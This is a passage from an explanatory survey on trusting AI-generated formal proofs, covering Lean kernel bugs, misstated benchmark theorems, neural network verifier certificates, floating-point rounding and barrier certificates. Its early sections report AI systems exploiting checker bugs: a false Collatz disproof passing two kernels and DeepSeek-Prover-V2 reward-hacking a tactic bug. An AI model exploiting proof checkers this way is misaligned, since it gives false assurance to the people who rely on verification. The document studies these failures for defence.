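The bug was in how the kernel handled certain recursive data types. To check such a type, the kernel builds a simplified copy of it. The copy omitted one kind of component, so the kernel never checked it, and an ill-formed expression there could lead to a contradiction. Lean's front end does check that component, so an attacker had to use a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. The developers describe this as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. In a later release candidate of Lean, the kernel also rejects another class of related suspect definitions.

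Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Comparator alone gave no protection, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release note, but with an up-to-date nanoda it would have rejected the proof.

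It is unclear how the AI system came to combine the two bugs. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only recently become available. If the model did read the report, it used public information about one checker's weaknesses to get past both checkers.

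### Other faults that AI systems found

An earlier case involved Lean's front end and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that at least three of the model's claimed solutions depended on a bug that made one tactic report success although no theorem had passed the normal kernel check. They conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, since the model may have found the bug by accident, but training that rewards acceptance would then reinforce its use. Rute (December 2025) warned that an AI system might even exploit a true soundness bug in Lean, though he said such tricks had been rare so far.

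Reports of kernel bugs became frequent in 2026. In March, people using Claude Opus 4.6 found some in Rocq, another proof assistant, and in checkers for Lean. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean (2026) released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hulin's bug mattered less than Kumar's because only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five could get past comparator if no external checker was enabled.

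That August version still accepted another proof of False. That proof is now a test case in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many kernels on the same examples. In the results for Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, nanoda and most other independent kernels reject the proof, but rpylean and nyaya accept it. The official kernel rejects it after a further fix.

In September the security firm Trail of Bits produced a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem using a bug it had found while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the bug was outside Lean's kernel. Lean lets a proof run compiled code for a long calculation and accept the answer as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. One text-handling function gave a different answer when compiled than it did under its logical definition, and the two answers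 together made a contradiction. Lean's editor marked the proof as complete, but the axiom from the compiled code appears in the list of axioms the proof uses, so a reader who permits only the standard axioms would reject it.

These discoveries could mean that the kernel is getting safer, because each bug is now fixed. They also show that some bugs went unnoticed through years of use, as happened with the checkers for solver proofs.

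### Why a rare bug matters more when the search is strong

A mathematician is unlikely to trigger any of these kernel bugs by accident, because they require a strange construction. An automated search that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to trigger one.

Suppose that each attempt to prove a claim produces a real proof with probability p and a false proof that the checker accepts with probability q. The share of accepted proofs that are false is then

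q / (p + q)

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a correct proof and a probability q = 0.0001 of producing a false proof that the checker accepts. If the claim is easy to prove and p is 0.9, about 0.01 per cent of accepted proofs are false. If the claim is true but hard to prove and p is 0.001, about 9 per cent are false. If the claim is false, p is zero and every accepted proof is false. The checker is equally reliable in all three cases, as measured by q, but the share of accepted proofs that are false also depends on p.

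Making more attempts does not change this share, but it makes at least one acceptance more likely. For a false claim, one attempt almost always fails, but 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one accepted proof. A search that continues until a proof of such a claim is accepted will eventually return a false proof.

Nobody has measured q for Lean, and it depends on the search as well as the kernel. It might be practically zero for a student's homework but could be much higher for an AI system that reads bug reports and is rewarded for every accepted proof. A more capable search also finds more real proofs of true claims, so the share of false acceptances among those claims may fall, but false claims have no real proofs to find, so for them only q can rise.

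With a perfectly sound checker, q is zero for every search, so the regulator in the insulin pump example could ignore where the proof came from. With an imperfect checker, how far the regulator can trust a proof depends partly on whether the search was trying to deceive, how many attempts it made and whether its training rewarded acceptance. If the pump's network can give a dose above ten units, any accepted proof that it can't exploits a fault somewhere.

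### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A false result can also get through when the kernel works correctly, because the theorem may not mean what people think it means. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems that AI developers use to measure how well their systems prove theorems. The versions contain about 10,000 problems in total, and the checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean mechanically confirmed a fault, for example by disproving the statement. Most of the others are warnings about risky notation, and the versions overlap, so the totals do not give an error rate.

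Some of the faulty theorems were vacuous. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, whatever B is. One problem in a collection called CombiBench was meant to be about the smallest number with a certain property, so its statement assumed that no smaller number had it. But under the definition used, every number had the property, so the assumption was contradictory and a prover could derive any conclusion from it. Similarly, "for every reading that is both below 40 and above 400, the dose is at most ten units" can be proved for any pump, even one that gives fatal doses.

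Other errors come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. Suppose an engineer uses natural numbers to state the dose limit as "ten minus the dose is never less than zero". The statement is true for a dose of fourteen, because Lean evaluates 10 − 14 as 0, so the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

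Sometimes the error is already in the problem before it is translated into Lean. A problem in ProverBench, another of the collections, gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The solution x = 0, y = 1 has u = 1, so the left side of the correct formula is 1, which is (2 + √3)⁰. The left side of the published formula is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version repeats the error and also does not define u.

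Provers score lower than they should when a problem statement is too strong, and higher when it is too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with confirmed errors. Two provers had solved none of these problems before the corrections. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

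A strong search is good at finding statements that are too weak, because they tend to have easy proofs. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a valid but trivial proof, whose shortness was the sign that something was wrong.

A second audit, *ProofGate* by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, suggests that misstatement is now the more common problem in benchmark results. It checked 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina. All passed the kernel-level check, although eleven of Kimina's used the compiled-code shortcut. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list one DeepSeek solution from the same benchmark as exploiting the front-end bug, so the two audits either examined different releases or disagree about that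 proof. An automatic comparison of the Lean statements with the original wording judged 15.2 per cent of DeepSeek's test problems to be misaligned. That is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found, but similar rates do not show that the comparison flagged the right problems. For a third prover, the released proof files contained only the problem statements, with "sorry" in place of each proof.

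Comparator can't detect this kind of failure when the trusted file contains the mistake. It also has a weakness when a problem leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the reader asks for a statement S and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when S does, hoping that S will be "true" or "false". The solver can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation warns that such answers always need another verifier, possibly a human.

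Language models can help find misstatements, but their reports are not yet reliable. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, it caught 91 per cent of the known errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real, so a person would still have to check the reports.

### More kernels and verified kernels

One way to reduce the danger from kernel bugs is to require several independent kernels to agree, though this does not help with misstated theorems. If a second kernel accepted only one in ten thousand of the false proofs that passed the first, q would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00000001. For the hard claim above, the share of false acceptances would fall from 9 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

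That figure assumes that a false proof triggers the second kernel's bugs only by chance, but Kumar's proof was designed to trigger them. An attacker who knows which kernels the reader will use can look for a proof that exploits a different bug in each. This is still harder than exploiting a bug in one kernel, and adding more kernels makes it harder still, provided that the reader keeps them up to date. The kernels also have to differ substantially. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design.

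Another approach is to prove the kernel correct, as Philipp's agents did for their checkers. Milawa, an early example, has a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) sets out the chain of proofs that covers the logic, the kernel, and the roughly 7,000 machine instructions of the Lisp system that runs the kernel. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. The bug Kumar exposed was real, but he had a commercial interest in exposing weaknesses in unverified kernels because his company uses Candle.

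Candle cannot check Lean proofs, because HOL Light uses a different and simpler logic. HOL Light's kernel has only about 500 lines, whereas Lean's has to handle the kind of complicated types that caused the July bug. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* draws lessons for Lean from the episode but concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

The nearest equivalent for Lean is Lean4Lean. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that it can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. He has proved parts of it correct, but the rules for nested types, where the July bug lay, were among those still unproved. When the work is complete, readers will still have to trust the hardware, the formal description of Lean's logic and the consistency of that logic, which Lean cannot prove.

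### Whether people would notice

Everyone who examined Kumar's disproof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Claude when asked to review it. In a May 2025 discussion of how to check hostile Lean code, Rute (2025) had said that nothing would ever completely replace human inspection.

But people examined this proof because they already doubted it. Mathematicians have failed for decades to settle the Collatz conjecture, so readers treat any claimed solution as probably wrong. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Sweeney (2025) had asked Lean users about an earlier attempt, and one replied that a proof of only 140 lines could not be true. In the calculation, these readers knew that p was close to zero.

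Suspicion did less harm to another surprising result that month, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is an old claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced it with the help of Claude Fable 5. The counterexample was an explicit map, so other people could calculate its properties themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians confirmed it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others checked it in Lean. A kernel bug in either system could not have changed the result of an ordinary calculation with the map.

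Long proofs are much harder to check by reading. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits, and no person could inspect them all for one malformed definition.

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether people will miss a flaw in an AI-generated Lean proof. One wins if, within a year, someone publishes such a proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. Either a misstated theorem or a bug in Lean would count. He expects to win because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive environment for training them.

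His opponent agrees that more bugs exist and that AI systems will exploit them, but thinks Lean programmers would find the exploits quickly. Comparator turns the proof into inert data, which they can examine safely with as many tools as they like, and one of those tools will probably flag an exploit that the kernel accepts. For example, Lean's front end immediately rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz proof when it is written as ordinary Lean source. He is worried about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

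The bet is about proofs important enough for experts to argue over. A proof that an insulin pump never exceeds ten units would surprise nobody, and two experienced readers might not spend even an hour on it.

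## Neural network verifiers that write out their proofs

The proof of the pump's dose limit would come from a network verifier, a program that searches for either a proof that a neural network satisfies a property or an input that violates it. Like solvers, verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, and a few now write out their proofs for a simpler program to check. However, these proofs describe a network that computes with exact numbers, so they don't account for rounding by the chip inside a pump.

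### Splitting on the ReLUs

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a limit on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output within the limit. For the pump, the region is the permitted range of readings and the limit is ten units.

Most verifiers handle networks made of ReLUs. A ReLU is a neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is active when the sum is zero or more and inactive when the sum is negative. When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network's computation is linear and easy to analyse. Verification is difficult because different inputs activate different ReLUs.

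Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the claim is that y stays below 1.5. The claim is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The way to bound y with the least computation is to pass ranges through the network one step at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ never both being positive.

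The verifier therefore splits the problem into two branches, one where x is at least zero and one where x is at most zero. In each branch it assumes that the claim fails, so that y ≥ 1.5, and looks for a contradiction. In the first branch h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x. This gives three inequalities:

- x ≤ 1
- y − x ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.5

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.5, so the inequalities imply 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. In the second branch y = −x, and the inequalities −x ≤ 1, y + x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5 add up to the same contradiction. Every permitted x falls into at least one branch, so y is always below 1.5.

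Researchers call this method branch and bound. One split was enough to determine whether each ReLU was active here, but a network with 300 ReLUs could need up to 2³⁰⁰ branches. Because the problem is NP-complete, nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers reduce the number of branches by tightening their bounds before they split. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input cannot be negative anywhere in the region, that ReLU is always active and needs no split.

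### Certificates that a checker only has to add up

To certify the claim about y, the verifier writes down the split and the inequalities it added together in each branch. In this example it adds each inequality once, but usually it has to multiply some of them by a positive number first. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs i₁, i₂ and i₃, each between 0 and 1. One ReLU receives i₁ − i₂ and outputs f₁, another receives 2i₂ + i₃ and outputs f₂, and the network's output is o = f₂ − f₁. The claim is that o is always above −2.

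In the branch where the first ReLU is active, f₁ = i₁ − i₂. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so f₂ ≥ 2i₂ + i₃. Together these give

o ≥ 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁

Since i₂ and i₃ are never negative and i₁ is at most 1, o is at least −1, which contradicts the assumption that o ≤ −2. To reach the contradiction by addition alone, the verifier has to add the inequality i₂ ≥ 0 three times, so its multiplier is 3.

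A theorem about linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a branch have no solution. Marabou, the best-known verifier that writes proofs, uses a version in which the linear part of the network becomes a set of equations A·v = 0. Here v lists all the variables, and each variable vⱼ has a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ. The certificate for a branch is a list w of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by w and adding them up gives a single equation

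c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0

To find the largest possible value of the left side, the checker uses the upper bound uⱼ wherever cⱼ is positive and the lower bound lⱼ wherever cⱼ is negative. If this value is below zero, the equation cannot hold, and no input in that branch breaks the limit.

A complicated linear-programming solver finds w, but the checker can verify it with multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case and that each bound has a legitimate source, such as the input region or a split.

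### Marabou's two checkers

Komendantskaya (2025) argues in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Verifiers also do most of their calculations with rounded numbers, which can lead to wrong answers even when the code has no bugs. The paper's title refers to proof-carrying code, Necula's idea from the 1990s, which Komendantskaya and others are extending to programs that contain neural networks.

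Marabou has been able to produce proofs since 2022. Each proof is a tree with a split at every fork and a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. The tree also contains lemmas, which record the bounds that Marabou tightened. These lemmas depend on how a ReLU behaves, so adding inequalities is not enough to justify them. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5, even if the best earlier bound on the input was 7. A checker therefore needs a short list of rules about ReLUs in addition to the arithmetic.

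The first checker for these proofs was a C++ program that nobody had proved correct. Komendantskaya mentions the precision of its floating-point calculations as one reason for doubt. Rounding matters because a total must be below zero to refute a branch, and a small error can move a total across zero.

Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a second checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that can run programs and prove theorems about them in the same language. This checker uses exact arithmetic and was the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs. It does not yet handle the lemmas about tightened bounds. Without them, Marabou loses one of its main ways of avoiding splits, so the checker with the strongest guarantee works only for small networks.

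### Shorter proofs

Proofs about even small networks can be very large. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise drones on avoiding collisions, have only 300 ReLUs each. In the baseline experiments in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), Marabou's proofs about these networks contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average.

Much of this turned out to be unnecessary. Marabou stores every lemma it finds in case it becomes useful later. In the example with three inputs, it would record that the second ReLU is always active, because 2i₂ + i₃ is never negative. But the refutation above used only the fact that a ReLU's output is never below its input, and the other branch doesn't need the lemma either. The minimiser starts from each refuted branch, works backwards through the bounds used in the refutation, and deletes every lemma it doesn't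 reach.

The minimiser can also delete some lemmas that the proof does use. Suppose the total for a branch is −2, and one bound in the calculation comes from a lemma that lowered a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. If the variable has coefficient 1, the total without the lemma is −1. This is still negative, so the contradiction still holds and the lemma can be deleted. The minimiser keeps removing lemmas, starting with those that contribute least, as long as the total stays negative.

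Across six collections of problems, the best version of the method reduced average proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. For ACAS Xu, the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8. Verification typically took 7 to 20 per cent longer. Originally, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu runs had run out of memory. When Isac and colleagues removed only the unused lemmas, none did, but 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

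The largest network in these experiments has seven layers of 250 ReLUs and recognises handwritten digits. Before minimisation, checking a proof about it took 1,633 seconds on average, while finding one took 1,278. Minimisation cut the checking time to 266 seconds. Marabou proved at most 122 of the 189 claims about this network within the time limit. Marabou's own checker, which has no correctness proof, checked the proofs.

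Another way to shorten a proof is to prove the claim about a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose merging neurons that behave alike and replacing their contribution with a range that contains it. In their example, two neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. The next layer multiplies the three outputs by 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network omits the three neurons and adds that range instead.

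The certificate then needs two parts, a proof that the smaller network obeys the limit and a proof that its range of outputs always contains the original network's output. A checker for the second part receives both networks and does not have to trust the program that merged the neurons. If the ranges are too wide, the smaller network may break the limit where the original does not, and the verifier has to try again with a more detailed version. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented the method when they described it, so nobody knew how much shorter the proofs would be.

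### Learning from refuted branches

*PICID* presents a verifier of the same name that uses proofs to speed up the search as well as to check it. The verifier combines Marabou with a SAT solver that has one Boolean variable for each ReLU, true when the ReLU is active. The SAT solver picks which ReLUs to treat as active, and Marabou checks whether the linear constraints rule out that choice.

Suppose the SAT solver has assumed that ReLUs 3 and 15 are active and ReLU 8 is inactive, and Marabou refutes this branch. The multipliers show which bounds the contradiction depends on. If none of those bounds came from the assumption about ReLU 8, then 3 and 15 cannot both be active, whether or not 8 is. PICID passes this to the SAT solver as a new clause, and the solver skips every remaining branch that assumes both are active. On claims that both programs could prove, PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times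 as fast as a version of Marabou that wrote proofs in the same format.

That format is Alethe, a standard for solvers that handle arithmetic as well as logic. PICID translates the SAT solver's LRAT steps and Marabou's multipliers into Alethe and joins them into one proof. Other tools use Alethe too, so a reader can check the proof with software that the verifier's developers did not write. Isac and colleagues used Carcara, an existing checker that does exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but a reader who distrusts it can use existing software to translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle.

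The table shows how many claims PICID reported as proved when it ran on 16 processor cores, and how many of those had a complete proof that Carcara accepted.

| Networks | ReLUs in each | Claims reported as proved | Complete proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 300 | 110 | 98 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 64 to 198 | 10 | 6 |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 128 | 263 | 216 |
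| MNIST (digit recognition) | 512 or 1,024 | 215 | 207 |

Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99 per cent of cases, but this figure covers only the proofs that Carcara finished checking. PICID reported 598 claims as proved, and 527 of them (88 per cent) ended with a complete and accepted proof. Twelve checks ran out of time or memory. Another 54 claims had no proof because PICID settled them in a preparatory step that the proofs don't cover.

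The five remaining cases show why the certificates are useful. Three proofs had gaps, and Carcara rejected the other two as invalid. PICID leaves a gap when it detects that rounding has corrupted a list of multipliers. On one control-system problem, PICID reported that no violation existed, although Marabou had found one. The proof of that wrong answer contained a gap, so a reader who insisted on complete proofs would have rejected the answer.

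Faster verifiers are harder to certify. NeuralSAT, another verifier that can write proofs, settled all 180 ACAS Xu problems, whereas PICID settled 155. NeuralSAT took about 76 seconds on average to prove a claim, and PICID took about ten minutes. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs passed a check, compared with 98 of PICID's. NeuralSAT's checker also has to call another large solver, which itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Much of NeuralSAT's speed comes from clever approximations, and justifying one of those step by step takes far more work than justifying a split.

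The networks verified this way are still small. A checker independent of the verifier has accepted proofs for networks with 1,024 ReLUs, and Marabou's own checker has handled networks with 1,750. A controller for an insulin pump might be that small. Large language models have billions of weights, and these results give no reason to think that branch and bound could produce a checkable proof about one.

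### The network in the proof and the network in the pump

PICID's preparatory step also turns the network and the claim into the equations that the proof is about. If it made a mistake there, Carcara could accept a valid proof about the wrong network, as happened with the solver that ignored a withdrawn assumption. Engineers also usually rescale an input, such as a glucose reading of 180, to a small range like −1 to 1 before the network receives it. A proof about the rescaled numbers implies a limit on the real dose only if someone also proves that the input and output conversions are correct. Komendantskaya treats this as a separate lemma in her account of what a complete proof about such a program should contain.

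A further difference remains even if all the equations are right, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers normally use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds off the rest. Double precision, a common format, keeps 53 of them. Just above 2⁵³ the numbers that the format can represent are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 is not among them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of a calculation can change its result. If the computer rounds down and works from left to right, then

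2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first line, the 1 disappears when the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

A ReLU with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software library and how many network inputs the computer processes at once. On some parallel hardware, the order changes from one run to the next. Because the rounding depends on the order, the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

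Szász and colleagues describe the problem by distinguishing two kinds of soundness. Let f(x) be the network's exact output, and let r(x) be the set of outputs it might produce when run in a given environment, meaning the hardware, software and number format. Suppose we want to prove that the output is never negative. For the pump, that output could be ten minus the dose.

- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it accepts, f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.
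- A verifier is practically sound if, whenever it accepts, z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x) and for every x in the region that the computer can represent.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier or the checker helps only with the first kind. The Imandra checker and Carcara can show that rounding inside Marabou or PICID did not invalidate a proof, but the proof is still about f, and the patient's dose comes from r. The proof is correct but does not establish the property for r, just as a proof that Lean accepts does not establish the intended theorem if someone misstated it.

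### Which orders the bounds cover

Many verifiers that claim to be sound under floating point use interval arithmetic. They compute a lower and an upper bound for each result, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove several propositions about this method for the simplest possible network, one that only adds constants.

Their first proposition is that the verifier's interval contains the exact sum, whatever order of addition the verifier uses. If the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest floating-point result, the lower end of its interval is also at or below every result that the running network could produce. Likewise, if it uses the order that gives the largest result, the upper end is at or above every such result. So if the running network always adds in one known order and the verifier follows it, the bounds are sound in practice.

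The second proposition is that in every environment where any order of addition is possible, there are inputs and an order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. For example, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right never rounds, so its interval contains only 1. The running network might add 2⁵³ and 1 first and produce 0. A verifier that used that order would round 2⁵³ + 1 both down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2, so its final interval, from 0 to 2, would contain both results.

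A verifier would therefore need to find the order of addition that gives the most extreme result. In their third proposition, Szász and colleagues rule out two natural guesses, adding the numbers from largest to smallest by value or by absolute value. They suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard in general, because a closely related problem is. More advanced verifiers track formulas instead of plain intervals, but for a sum of constants they do nearly the same calculation and fail in the same way.

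None of the eight existing verifiers tested was practically sound. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs on which the running network violated a verifier's guarantee.

### How often rounding makes a certificate false

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters in ordinary use. He examined a different kind of certifier, one that does no branching. It checks whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a given image x. Let m(x) be the lead of the winning class over a rival, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast this lead can change as the image changes. The answer is safe from that rival if

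m(x) > L · ε

Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier that does this calculation in exact arithmetic. The certifier is conservative because L usually overstates how fast the lead changes, so one might expect it to tolerate any rounding in the running network.

Murray found false certificates for all three of the normally trained networks he tried, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far smaller than any change that matters in practice. At the distances people normally use, his search found none for any real test image.

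Murray then altered the weights of the digit-recognition network to make its rounding errors much larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, he found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. In altered versions of the other two networks, 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. These are minimum figures, since his search could have missed some.

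Rounding is probably a small risk for an engineer who trained a network honestly and proved its limit with room to spare. But a regulator cannot count on the manufacturer's honesty. The certifier's calculations looked almost the same for the normal network and the altered one, so a regulator could not have told from the certificates which kind the manufacturer had submitted.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

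One remedy is to avoid floating point. A fixed-point network stores every number as a whole multiple of some step, such as a thousandth. Adding these numbers works like adding whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the total fits in the space allotted to it. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard recommended a similar approach. Converting a trained network to fixed point changes its outputs slightly, so the manufacturer would have to verify the converted network rather than the original.

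Another remedy is to keep floating point but fix the order of every operation. By the first proposition above, interval bounds are then sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This would suit a pump that runs one program on one simple chip. It is harder on a graphics processor, where much of the speed comes from doing additions in parallel. The certificate also depends on the software environment, so a library update could change the order of the additions and invalidate the proof even if the network's weights stayed the same.

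Murray's own remedy is to bound the effect of rounding and subtract it. He could not simply look for a larger L, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, and no Lipschitz constant allows for that. Instead he keeps the exact network's L and calculates two error bounds. E₁ limits how far rounding can move the lead at the image x itself, and E₂ limits how far it can move the lead at any image within ε of x. If m̂(x) is the lead that the running network produces, the new test is

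m̂(x) − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

At x, the exact network's lead is at least m̂(x) − E₁. Moving to a nearby image reduces that lead by at most L · ε. At the nearby image, the running network's lead is at most E₂ below the exact network's. So if m̂(x) − E₁ − L · ε − E₂ is positive, the running network assigns both images the same class.

He calculates the errors one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible deviation after one layer, the largest deviation after the next is

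α · D + β

where α limits how much the next layer can magnify an existing error and β limits the new rounding error that it adds. The input itself has no error, so the first D is zero. At each layer he also checks that no number becomes too large for the format, since the error formulas fail if one does.

These bounds hold for any order of addition, so they address the problem that Szász and colleagues raised, as long as each operation follows the standard rounding rules. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image. The stricter test lost little on most of the networks he tried. It lost more on one that classifies colour photographs, but he recovered most of that loss by also running the network at higher precision and measuring the actual error. At half precision, which keeps only 11 significant binary digits, the error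 bounds became too large for the method to be useful.

Murray developed the theory with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. He reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The formal proof covers less than the argument on paper because it fixes one order of addition. The certifier he ran is a separate Python program that he also wrote with AI help, and nobody has verified it. Users therefore have to trust that the program implements the theorem.

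His certifier covers a small neighbourhood around one input, whereas the pump's dose limit applies to the whole range of readings. A single Lipschitz constant would probably be too crude for such a large region. But a manufacturer could use a verifier such as PICID to prove that the exact dose never exceeds 9.9 units, and an error bound like Murray's to prove that rounding never adds as much as 0.1. The regulator would then have to check both certificates and trust that the chip rounds according to the standard.

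## Learned controllers and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A limit on the dose covers one reading at a time. But each dose changes the patient's later readings, and several doses below ten units can add up to an overdose. Proving that the patient stays safe therefore requires considering the pump together with a world model, a mathematical description of the environment, here how the patient's body responds to insulin. Control engineers have certificates for claims of this kind, and a group of AI researchers wants to extend the approach to AI systems in general.

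### Certificates for a system that keeps running

A controller is a program that repeatedly measures the state of a system and chooses an action. Let x be the state, u the action and x′ the state one step later. Take a very simplified patient whose state is a single number, the difference between the glucose level and its target, on a scale where ±1 is dangerous. Suppose that

x′ = 0.5x + u

so that half of any difference disappears by itself at each step. The action u is the effect of giving more or less insulin than usual, and the pump cannot produce an effect larger than 0.4 in either direction. The patient starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and every state with |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe.

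Simulating a thousand steps would not show what happens on the next one. A barrier certificate gets around this by dealing with a single step. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every action the controller may take.

The system starts where B is zero or less, no unsafe state lies in that region, and every step from the region stays in it, so the system is never unsafe. For the simplified patient, B(x) = |x| − 0.8 works. Starting states have |x| of at most 0.5 and unsafe states have |x| of at least 1, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds because if |x| ≤ 0.8, then |x′| is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8.

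Engineers call the set |x| ≤ 0.8 invariant because the system cannot leave it. The proof assumes only that the controller respects the limit on u, so it would hold for a neural network that nobody understands, and even for one that always adjusted the insulin in the wrong direction.

The certificate for reaching the target, as opposed to staying out of danger, is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region, and smaller after every step, V(x′) < V(x), unless the system is already at the target. V acts like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. If the pump makes no adjustments, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for the patient, because each step divides it by four. In continuous time, the last condition becomes that the rate of change of V along the system's motion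 is negative.

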